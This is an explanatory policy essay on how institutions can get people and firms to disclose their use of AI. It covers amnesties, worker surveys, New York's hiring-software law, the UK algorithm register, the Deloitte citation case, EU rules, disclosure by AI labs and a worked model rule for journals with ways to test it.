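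**The institution should offer only one amnesty.** A window of two or three months would give people time to go through old drafts. A promise never to offer another amnesty is hard to believe, because the institution will be tempted to do so whenever it discovers a lot of undeclared use. The promise is more credible if the amnesty marks something that happens only once, such as the institution's first clear rule on AI. Forgiveness is also fairer at that point, because many people will not have known what to declare. Later revisions to the rule can apply only to new work, so they won't require another amnesty. Anyone who comes forward after the window closes should still get a lower penalty than someone who is caught, but one high enough to discourage waiting.

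**The person has to correct the record.** A private email that says "I sometimes used ChatGPT" doesn't help readers. In each declaration, the author should name the work, describe what AI did in it and confirm that they have now checked the references and figures. The journal can attach a short note to the paper. Publishing all the notes on the same day, in the same neutral wording, would probably reduce embarrassment, because no single author would stand out. An institution could let people who failed to disclose only a minor use add the disclosure without review, as the IRS did for those who had paid their taxes and only failed to file a form.

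**The amnesty should forgive only the missing declaration.** It shouldn't cover invented data, a client's leaked files or advice that hurt someone, and it should exclude anything already under investigation. An email to a journal after an inquiry has begun, like the one Dartmouth's provost sent, would come too late. These exclusions give the people with the most serious things to report the least reason to report them. The institution can reduce this problem by excluding acts rather than people. An author who hid routine editing in nine papers and invented interviews in a tenth could then correct the nine without penalty. The tenth would fall under the ordinary rules, with whatever reduction in penalty the institution promises to people who report their own serious breaches.

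Some authors won't know whether they qualify for the amnesty. Someone may suspect that a chatbot made up a reference in an old article but be afraid to check, because finding it could disqualify them. It would help to let them first describe the problem anonymously to an ombudsman and get a written answer that binds the institution as long as the description was accurate. An honest mistake that the author finds and fixes during the amnesty period should count as a correction, since readers are better off once the false reference is gone.

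## When the discloser is an organisation

Unlike an analyst who declares her own AI use, a firm that has to tell a client about AI use knows only what its staff have told it. If staff declare half of their AI use to their managers, and the firm passes on half of that, the client learns of a quarter of it.

The firm may also prefer not to ask its staff whether they used AI. Suppose it would lose $10,000 in fees by telling a client that AI did part of a report, and $200,000 in total if the client caught it hiding this. The client has a 10 percent chance of finding out. A firm that knows about the AI use should disclose it, because hiding it costs $20,000 on average. But if the client punishes only deliberate concealment, a firm that never asked loses only the $10,000 in fees if the client finds out, or $1,000 on average, so it does best to stay ignorant. A contract that makes the firm liable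 whether or not it knew removes this advantage, because ignorance then also costs $20,000 on average.

### How many workers hide AI use from their employers

The largest survey, by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, covered 48,340 people worldwide. Briefly's *Researchers asked almost 50,000 people how they use AI* reports that 57 percent of employees admitted to hiding their AI use and presenting AI-generated content as their own. Only 58 percent of respondents said they intentionally used AI for work, so the 57 percent presumably covers only employees who use AI.

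Other surveys used different questions. Fortune (2025) reported that WalkMe, a software company owned by SAP, asked American workers whether they hid AI use to avoid judgment. The following year's results, in Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026), include the share who passed off AI-generated work as their own. According to HRreview's *Most workers ‘hide their AI use as training gap widens’*, Cornerstone, which sells learning technology, counted weekly AI users who didn't always disclose their use, a group that includes anyone who forgot once. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* describes a survey for the software company Slingshot. In *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI*, Caldwell (2026) cites a ResumeBuilder survey that singled out workers worried about layoffs.

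| Survey | People surveyed | What they admitted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG and University of Melbourne | 48,340 worldwide | Hiding AI use and presenting AI content as their own | 57% |
| WalkMe, 2025 | Over 1,000 in the US | Hiding AI use to avoid judgment | 48.8% |
| WalkMe, 2026 | 2,037 in the US | Passing off AI-generated work as their own | 32.5% |
| Cornerstone | 2,000 in the UK | Not always disclosing AI use (weekly users only) | 81% |
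| Slingshot | 500 in the US | Hiding AI use | 45% |
| ResumeBuilder, 2026 | 1,000 in the US | Never telling their manager that AI was doing the work (workers worried about layoffs only) | 62.8% |

Averaging these figures would be a mistake. Several sponsors also sell workplace software or training, so they have some interest in showing that workplaces are disorganised.

Much of what is counted as hiding in the surveys may just be not mentioning AI. In Slingshot's survey, 57 percent of the workers aged 45 to 60 who didn't disclose AI use said they saw no need to. Those under 29 more often feared being judged. Fear of losing a job seems to matter less overall, since BriefGlance's *45% of Employees Conceal AI Use at Work, Citing Perception Fears* reports that 24 percent mentioned it. But in the ResumeBuilder survey, concealment rose to 74.3 percent at companies that had laid people off. An employee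 there who admits that a chatbot does a former colleague's work may reasonably worry about more layoffs.

In WalkMe's surveys, the share of respondents who said they had passed off AI work as their own fell from 48.7 percent in 2025 to 32.5 percent in 2026. People may have become more honest, or they may have come to see AI-assisted work as their own.

Some employers have banned AI tools. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports that about two thirds of office workers admitted to using AI they believed their employer prohibited (72 percent at large employers, 60 percent at small ones). A third of AI users said they would avoid telling a manager. In WalkMe's 2025 survey, 53.4 percent of top executives also said they hid their own AI use, and they are the people who would sign a firm's disclosure to a client.

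### New York's law on hiring software

Local Law 144 took effect in New York City in July 2023. It applies to employers that use certain software to help decide whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor test the software for racial and sex bias every year, and they must post the results and tell candidates that the software will assess them.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents as a job applicant would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

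This doesn't show how many of the others broke the law, because the law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other evidence. An employer that gives the score the same weight as an interview doesn't have to disclose anything, while a competitor with identical software might. Employers judge for themselves whether the law covers them, and outsiders have no formal way to challenge that judgement. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that complied but not those that failed to.

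An employer that knows the law applies may still prefer to post nothing. The law sets no limit on bias, but a bad audit result could become evidence in a discrimination lawsuit, so D could be very large. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. If the city has a 1 percent chance of catching an employer that posts nothing, the expected penalty for a year is at most about $5,500.

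Some employers apparently did this calculation. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for audits of software the law covered and then declined to post them. The published audits also look suspiciously good. They compare how often the software selects people from different groups, and US regulators start to suspect discrimination when one group's rate is below 80 percent of another's. Only nine of the 386 published ratios fell below that level, although auditors said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market do. Job applicants can't treat an employer's silence as a bad sign, as they should in theory, because many silent employers may not use such software at all.

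Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024 and found them for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the city department responsible for enforcement relied on complaints. But an applicant who never gets a notice has no reason to complain, and those who tried would have struggled, because three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline never reached the department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology vendor's blog post, reports two complaints in two years.

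The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. So the city was missing most potential violations even among employers that had published them. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble with employers that disclosed nothing, which are the ones a disclosure law most needs to catch.

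The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking them to demonstrate their software. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since become more aggressive in general, with more money and staff, but that doesn't show it is pursuing undisclosed hiring software.

The law did change some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some employers gave up such software altogether, even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told the *Null Compliance* researchers that it used the software elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Avoiding the software may be a good result if it was biased, but is needless otherwise.

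Requiring every employer above a certain size to state whether it uses software to score candidates would fix part of the problem, as a required answer does on a journal's submission form. Employers that think the law doesn't apply to them would also have to explain why. Investigators could then check a random sample of the employers that answered no.

### Government registers of algorithms

Governments also ask their own departments to disclose AI use. The United Kingdom launched the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021, according to the Open Government Partnership. Public bodies fill in a standard form explaining what an algorithmic tool does and how they use it, and the government publishes the completed records in a register.

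At first, participation was voluntary, and few organisations took part. Computer Weekly reported that the register held seven records by March 2024, although the government had hundreds of AI-related contracts. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending, found that only 8 of 32 organisations it surveyed said they always or usually complied with the standard.

The government announced in February 2024 that the standard would become mandatory for central departments, and it published the detailed rules that December in *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024). Departments and some other public bodies must publish a record for any tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or that deals with the public directly. They probably don't have to publish one when a civil servant uses a chatbot to tidy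 up an internal memo.

A minister told Parliament in July 2025 that the register had over 70 records (Parallel Parliament, *Public Sector*, 2025). In November another minister said it had "over 36", presumably relying on an out-of-date briefing.

 A reader who relied on Parallel Parliament's record of that answer would have thought the register had shrunk by half.

The government then promised that by the end of 2025 it would publish a record for every tool that departments had identified by March of that year as covered, so any failure would be visible. OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* reports that it did so and that the register reached 125 records. The mandate, the deadline and the public criticism all came within two years, so we can't tell which contributed most to the rise from seven records, but requests alone had clearly not been enough.

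The promise covered only the tools that departments had identified. Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) explains that each organisation lists its own tools. A department that overlooks a tool, or decides that it doesn't significantly influence decisions, can therefore leave it out and still meet the target. New York City also relies on agencies to report their own AI tools. City & State (2026) reports that the State Comptroller raised concerns about this, though the city said its latest annual list was the longest yet.

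An auditor could check such lists against records kept for other reasons. Purchase records are the obvious choice, because a department usually has to pay for a tool whether or not it wants to disclose it. But they wouldn't include free chatbots or software that staff built themselves.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte, under a contract worth about A$440,000, to review the system for enforcing welfare recipients' obligations. The report, published in July 2025, cited academic papers that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment (Newsday, 2025). Chris Rudge, a welfare law researcher at Sydney University, noticed the errors.

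Deloitte had been open about some of its AI use. It had asked the department for permission to analyse computer code with a tool based on ChatGPT, and the department had agreed. But in a letter released by the Australian Department of Finance, Deloitte explained that its staff had also used ChatGPT and the firm's own chatbot at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations.

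Deloitte had already taken most of the steps an employer might take. It gave staff an approved chatbot, trained everyone on the team to use AI responsibly and told them to check the output against the sources. They checked it but missed some of the errors. Deloitte also had an internal policy on telling clients about AI use, which it acknowledged its staff hadn't followed.

The client also did not get a full explanation once the errors were public. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its client, the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, knew the cause. In a September 2025 letter, the client department replied that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never attributed them to generative AI. It asked Deloitte to correct the claim and repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Deloitte sent a corrected report later that month, with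 a covering letter that said the methodology now mentioned the approved code-analysis tool but listed no similar addition about the citations.

CFO Dive confirms that Deloitte paid the refund, which was about 22 percent of the original contract value. The errors triggered the refund, and if the citations had been correct, probably nobody would have asked how staff had formatted them. Deloitte may lose much more from the exposure than from the refund. By December 2025 the Department of Finance was reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved government suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

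### What the new contracts ask

Australia already had suitable contract terms when Deloitte's report came out, but agencies had to choose to add them. Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* (2025) dates Australia's model AI clauses to March 2025, three months after Deloitte's contract began. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* explains that they require a supplier to get written approval before using an AI system.

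The government has since put AI terms into the standard documents for two of its main panels of consultants and contractors. Under the version released by the Australian Department of Finance, an agency can forbid AI or consent to it. If the agency consents, the supplier must state which systems it proposes to use, how and to what extent. The supplier may then use only the systems the agency has approved, and must check their output and keep detailed records. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A* scheduled similar clauses to be added to the government's general contract templates in early 2026. Suppliers remain responsible for the work whether or not they used AI, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Australian Public Service AI Plan 2025*.

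Under these terms, Deloitte's citation work would have been a clear breach unless the agency had approved it, but it's less certain that the agency would have found out. A supplier describes its planned AI use when it bids, and probably nobody at Deloitte was thinking in December about formatting the footnotes of a report it would deliver six months later. The duty to keep records is more promising, but a record exists only if the chatbot's user made one or the software did so automatically.

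An agency could ask again on delivery. The partner in charge would list every AI system the team had used and confirm that they had asked each member. If the firm is liable for undeclared use whether or not the partner knew, the partner has good reason to ask properly. The firm should also promise staff that a truthful answer at that stage won't count against them, because otherwise those who used AI will sign denials.

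American guidance focuses on the bid. Sample wording from the US Department of Commerce (2026) requires vendors to disclose whether AI helped prepare any part of their proposal, including the pricing, and to name the tools. A vendor that ignores the rules may lose its chance at the contract. Most vendors will probably have used AI somewhere in a long proposal, so the government may learn little from the disclosure about the work it eventually pays for.

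### What the European Union requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known transparency law for AI, covers little of this ordinary office work. Companies that supply AI systems must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious, and must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Organisations that use AI must label deepfakes and tell people when a system is reading their emotions or sorting them by biometric traits. They must also label AI-generated text they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

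These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, with a few extra months allowed for marking the output of systems already on the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for larger companies, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher.

A report like Deloitte's would probably have needed no label in Europe, because staff reviewed it and the firm took responsibility for it. The exemption is understandable, since without it every spell-checked press release might need a label. But it relies on human review, and Deloitte's reviewers missed invented references.

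### What AI companies say about their own research

AI companies also use AI to build their next models. Governments and the public have an interest in knowing how much, because AI that greatly sped up its own development would leave less time to prepare for its effects. At present they rely mostly on what the companies choose to disclose.

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal index of AI capability had risen steadily, and about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. Then, in an interview published on November 29, Koray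 Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements can both be true. Suppose the capability index rises by 12 points a year. The company could release four models that each gain 3 points, or six that each gain 2. If AI helped it move from four releases to six, AI would be a major factor in the faster releases even though the yearly rate stayed the same. AI might also be making up for research problems that are getting harder, so that progress would have slowed without it.

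They are harder to reconcile on the reasons for success. If the "recent gains" include Gemini 4 Argon, the October report credits computing power and investment with a success that Kavukcuoglu attributes partly to AI. He may have had later work in mind. An outsider can't settle this without the underlying data.

No American or EU law appears to require a company to publish how much of its research AI does. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, comes fairly close. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. It also forbids materially false statements about such risks. But a developer can comply without giving a figure for AI's share of its research, and no official routinely checks the figures that companies volunteer.

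Securities law is a partial check because it forbids companies to mislead investors about anything important, even things they had no duty to mention. So far regulators have mainly used it against firms that overstated their use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had made false claims about their AI. Delphia had said it fed clients' data into its AI to predict which companies would do well, but it had not done so. In April 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They said he had told investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

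Employees exaggerate too. In WalkMe's 2026 survey, 28.3 percent admitted to pretending to know about AI in a meeting, down from 45.2 percent a year earlier. A rule written on the assumption that everyone wants to hide AI use will not address this.

An organisation can have reasons to exaggerate its AI use to one audience and keep quiet about it to another. Investors may pay more for a consulting firm that uses a lot of AI, while its clients may ask for a discount. If the firm tells investors that AI helps with 60 percent of its reports but declares AI use to clients on only 10 percent, clients have good reason to ask whether AI was used on the others.

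## A complete rule worked through with numbers, and how to tell if it fails

In this invented example, 1,000 people submit papers to a journal; 600 want to use AI and 400 don't. Using AI would be worth 30 days' pay to each of the 600. Honest disclosure (D) would cost 300 of them 2 days' pay each, another 200 of them 10 days' pay each, and the other 100 of them 40 days' pay each.

Each of the 600 can declare AI use and lose D, hide it and lose q(D + F + R) on average, or give it up and forgo the 30. They choose whichever costs least. Under the starting rule, q is 0.05 and F + R is 100. Four other rules change those numbers:

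- the heavier penalty raises F + R to 400;
- cheaper honesty cuts everyone's D to a quarter;
- more detection raises q to 0.3;
- the combined rule cuts D to a quarter and raises q to 0.15.

The 100 people with the most to lose would respond like this:

| Rule | Loss from declaring | Average loss from hiding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rule | 40 | 0.05 × (40 + 100) = 7 | Hide |
| Heavier penalty | 40 | 0.05 × (40 + 400) = 22 | Hide |
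| Cheaper honesty | 10 | 0.05 × (10 + 100) = 5.5 | Hide |
| More detection | 40 | 0.3 × (40 + 100) = 42 | Give up AI |
| Combined rule | 10 | 0.15 × (10 + 100) = 16.5 | Declare |

Suppose the journal also wrongly punishes 1 percent of the people who used no AI. The last column counts only the F + R that these people lose, not D.

| Rule | Declare | Hide | Give up AI | Hiders caught | Non-users punished | Non-users' total loss |
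|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rule | 300 | 300 | 0 | 15 | 4 | 400 |
| Heavier penalty | 500 | 100 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1,600 |
| Cheaper honesty | 500 | 100 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 400 |
| More detection | 500 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 5 | 500 |
| Combined rule | 600 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 400 |

Increasing the penalty and making disclosure less burdensome produce the same number of declarations, but the losses fall on different people. Under the heavier penalty, four of the nine people punished never used a chatbot, and together they lose 1,200 more days' pay. Making disclosure less burdensome leaves every AI user better off than under the starting rule. Under the last two rules, nobody hides AI use, so everyone the journal punishes is innocent.

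The table assumes that non-users answer truthfully, but some might not. Under the heavier penalty, a non-user with a D of 2 expects to lose about 4 days' pay to a false accusation, and could avoid that by falsely declaring AI use. The same problem arises when D is only 0.5, because the expected loss is then about 1 day's pay. The journal would have to cut its false accusation rate below about 0.5 percent to remove the temptation.

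How the journal raises q also matters. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, trained a detector for each of 23 AI models and set each detector to flag 1 percent of human-written abstracts. Flagging an abstract when any detector flagged it caught nearly all the AI text, but also flagged 11.9 percent of the human-written abstracts. A journal that punished every such flag would punish about 48 of the 400 non-users, and non-users' total losses would be three times those under the heavier penalty.

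### Where the ranking changes

The combined rule comes out best only if the journal can cut D to a quarter, and nobody has shown that a journal can. If it can only halve D, the 100 people with the most to lose would lose 20 by declaring and 18 by hiding, so they hide. The combined rule then does no better than the heavier penalty. More detection is the only rule that still ends concealment, but it makes 100 people give up AI. Even with D only halved, the journal could get all 600 to declare by raising q in the combined rule from 0.15 to 0.17.

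Detection can also get worse even if the journal changes nothing. Nakajima and Mizuno gave a commercial detector abstracts that the 23 models had rewritten. It caught 93.5 percent of those rewritten by GPT-5 but 20 percent of those rewritten by Muse-Glimmer, a later model from Meta. The last column below shows what happens if every q falls to a quarter.

| Rule | As first assumed | If D can only be halved | If detection falls to a quarter |
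|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rule | 300 declare, 300 hide | No change | 600 hide |
| Heavier penalty | 500 declare, 100 hide | No change | 300 declare, 300 hide |
| Cheaper honesty | 500 declare, 100 hide | No change | 300 declare, 300 hide |
| More detection | 500 declare, 100 give up AI | No change | 300 declare, 300 hide |
| Combined rule | 600 declare | 500 declare, 100 hide | 500 declare, 100 hide |

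### A model rule

The combined rule could look like this at a journal. An employer would need to change the details.

> 1. Scope. Authors may use AI for any part of their work. This rule applies to every submission, including those made without AI.

Because the journal allows AI, authors who declare using it aren't admitting wrongdoing. Anything the journal wants to forbid, such as putting confidential data into a chatbot, belongs in a separate rule with its own promise of leniency.

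> 2. Authors answer yes or no to four questions. Did AI produce or alter any data or images? Did it write code or do analysis behind a reported result? Did it supply a hypothesis, an argument or a step in a proof? Did it write more than a paragraph of the text? For each yes, authors add one line on what AI did and what they checked. Language editing and translation have a separate box that needs no explanation.

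ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* takes a similar approach. It requires every paper to include a section on AI use and lists the tasks that authors must declare. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 of these sections from submissions to the 2027 conference. In 98 of them, authors declared help with code or something more substantial, and none of the 160 said that no AI was used. Only 16 percent of the previous year's disclosures mentioned code. The more specific questions may have led authors to disclose more substantial uses, but AI use probably also grew during the year.

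ICLR's list has a loophole, though. Authors must declare when AI helped "implement methods", but declaring when it helped "create or edit software code" is only recommended. An author who used a chatbot to program the experiment could reasonably choose the second description. The model rule avoids this by having authors state what the code was for.

> 3. A staff member who takes no part in the decision reads the answers. Reviewers and the deciding editor see them only after recording their judgements. Readers see them in the published paper.

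This clause is meant to provide most of the cut in D. It should cover AI reviewers as well as human ones. Leysen and colleagues gave six AI reviewers the same 150 papers with different statements about AI use. They found no evidence that the reviewers marked papers down for AI help with writing, code or research. But three of the six gave lower ratings when told that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, and all six did when told that AI had done everything. In a simulation, the statement about the agent raised the share of previously accepted papers that those three rejected by 8 to 18 percentage points, compared with a repeat review alone.

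The clause protects other authors too. Declaring AI translation may reveal that an author isn't a native English speaker, so Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* that conferences hide declarations of language help during review. *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026) argues that people may distrust even a truthful claim not to have used AI, so the journal should hide the "no" answers as well.

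> 4. Promise. A yes answer does not count against a paper. The journal checks references, data and code with the same care whatever the authors answered. If anyone later accuses the authors of hiding AI use, their declaration counts as evidence in their favor.

Equal checking means the journal can't use declarations to decide which papers to check most closely. A small software project might not accept that limit. The rule's last sentence follows another of Mohapatra and Pruthi's suggestions by giving authors something in return for declaring.

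> 5. Penalty. If authors leave out a use that the questions cover, the journal returns the paper, and they may resubmit it with a full declaration after six months. If they deny it when an editor asks and the editor proves the use, the journal rejects the paper permanently. If they only forgot the language box, the journal adds the missing line.

A plain warning for a first omission would keep 500 of the 600 honest if q is 0.15, D is cut to a quarter, and the warning, including the damage to the author's reputation, is equivalent to losing 20 days' pay. The other 100 would declare only if the penalty for getting caught were equivalent to more than about 57 days' pay on top of D. A six-month delay should come closer to that for someone who needs the publication, and the journal can cut it short if it finds it made a mistake.

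> 6. Audit. The journal picks one submission in six at random and asks its authors for drafts, any chat logs and a short conversation. All authors keep their drafts until the journal has decided on the paper. A detector's result is never enough for a finding, and authors may reply before anyone makes one. The journal publishes the audit results every year.

If an audit proves 60 percent of the concealment it examines, and the journal still catches 5 percent in other ways, auditing one paper in six raises q to nearly 15 percent. In theory, auditing about 75 of the 1,000 papers would be just enough, because the last 100 people declare once q passes 9 percent. But the journal needs some margin in case authors underestimate q.

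ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires similar records. Anyone who used an LLM to write or edit a review must also submit their original assessment and their exchanges with the LLM. These records are good evidence, but reviewers who don't disclose their LLM use avoid the extra work, so the requirement raises D. Under the model rule, everyone keeps drafts and only those picked for an audit have to show them.

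> 7. **Late correction.** Authors may correct their answers without penalty until the reviews arrive. After that, authors who correct an answer before the journal asks must recheck the paper's references, data and code, and the journal publishes a short correction.

The 100 people with the most to lose give up 10 days' pay if they declare on time and an average of 16.5 if they hide their AI use. Coming forward late should cost them an amount between the two. If rechecking takes about five days, coming forward late costs them 15 days' pay.

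### Signs that the rule is failing

| Sign | What it suggests | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| Declared use stays flat while estimated use rises | Authors still lose less by hiding | Who sees the answers, or the audit rate |
| Many papers carry the same statement | The question is too general, or authors have a stock answer to copy | The questions |
| Authors leave the form blank | They don't know the rule, or have noticed that nobody checks | The submission system, so that it requires an answer |
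| Nobody corrects a declaration late, though audits keep finding undeclared use | Coming forward costs too much, or authors don't trust the terms | The late-correction clause |
| The journal rejects declared papers more often than similar undeclared ones | Editors or reviewers are breaking the promise | Their access to the answers |
| Most accused authors win their appeals | The journal is accusing the wrong people | The evidence it needs for a finding |

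Blank forms can be common even when an answer is supposedly compulsory. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) reports that 74 percent of students at one UK business school didn't complete the AI declaration on their coursework coversheet.

Some of these signs can mislead. Declared rates largely reflect where publishers ask about AI use, as Cokyasar says of engineering articles, so a rise may not mean that authors have become more honest. Estimated use can also appear to fall because the detector is out of date. Nakajima and Mizuno trained a detector only on earlier OpenAI models, and it caught just 27 percent of GPT-5's rewrites. A journal should therefore test its detector on text from each major new model before comparing one year with the next.

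Rejection rates are the hardest to interpret. WashU's *Analysis reveals AI's impact on research, journals* (2026) reports that among papers submitted to the journal *Organization Science*, those with very low AI scores were the most likely to be published. At the cancer journals, Evanko and Di Natale found that editors were substantially more likely to reject papers containing AI text before peer review. These patterns could appear even if editors ignored declarations.

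Suppose a journal rejects 90 percent of weak papers and 60 percent of strong ones, whether or not they declare AI use. If two thirds of the declared papers are weak but only one third of the undeclared ones are, it will reject 80 percent of declared papers and 70 percent of undeclared ones. The journal can check whether a gap like this reflects quality or a penalty for declaring by comparing papers of similar quality. A better test is to show the declaration only to some reviewers, chosen at random. To test AI reviewers, a journal can follow Leysen and colleagues by keeping the paper the same and changing only the disclosure statement.

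### Testing the rule before everyone has to follow it

A journal can test some clauses by giving different papers different forms. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar test at the journal PLOS ONE. The researchers took 1,689 papers on animal research and asked a randomly chosen half of the authors to complete a reporting checklist. Authors, editors and reviewers didn't know about the trial, and most members of an ethics committee the researchers consulted considered that acceptable. No paper in either group met every item on the checklist, and reporting improved on only one of its 38 items. Nobody had compared the completed checklists with the papers, which suggests that a disclosure form may also do little if nobody checks the answers.

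Audits and penalties can't be tested in secret, because they deter only people who know about them. A publisher can test them by introducing the rule at whole journals in random order. With 12 journals, three could adopt it each quarter until all of them have it. Researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (Hargreaves, Copas and colleagues, 2015) recommends it mainly when an organisation has to phase something in anyway, and advises comparing groups with and without the change in the same period. For AI disclosure, a before-and-after comparison would mix up the rule's effect with the growth in AI use. *Introducing the new CONSORT extension for stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials* (Hemming, Taljaard and Grimshaw, 2019) describes a guideline for reporting the results.

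An employer should stagger the rule by office or department, choosing units whose staff don't compete in the same appraisals.

If people object to random assignment, the institution can limit it to those who don't mind. ICML did this in its trial of reviewing policies. Kim and colleagues explain that 16,877 papers came from authors who had accepted either policy, and the conference randomly moved 10 percent of those papers to the strict one. The drawback is that people who accept either policy may behave differently from everyone else.

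The main outcome to measure should be undeclared use, because a rise in declarations might consist of boilerplate. The publisher can audit a random sample of papers under both the old and new rules, using auditors who don't know which rule applied. At journals still under the old rule, the audits should take place after the decision and have no consequences for authors, or they will change behaviour there.

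Suppose the new rule cuts undeclared use from 30 to 10 percent of papers, and an audit can prove it in 60 percent of the papers where it occurred. About 110 audits under each rule would give the publisher an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If undeclared use falls only to 20 percent, the publisher needs about 550 under each rule. Assigning whole journals to one rule or the other usually takes more audits, because papers in the same journal tend to be alike. Hargreaves and colleagues suggest using simulations to work out how many.

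The publisher should also record how many authors use AI, how many non-users it accuses, and how it treats declared papers. If it can test only one clause properly, it should test the one on who sees the answers, because the combined rule depends on a large cut in D, the number with the least evidence behind it.
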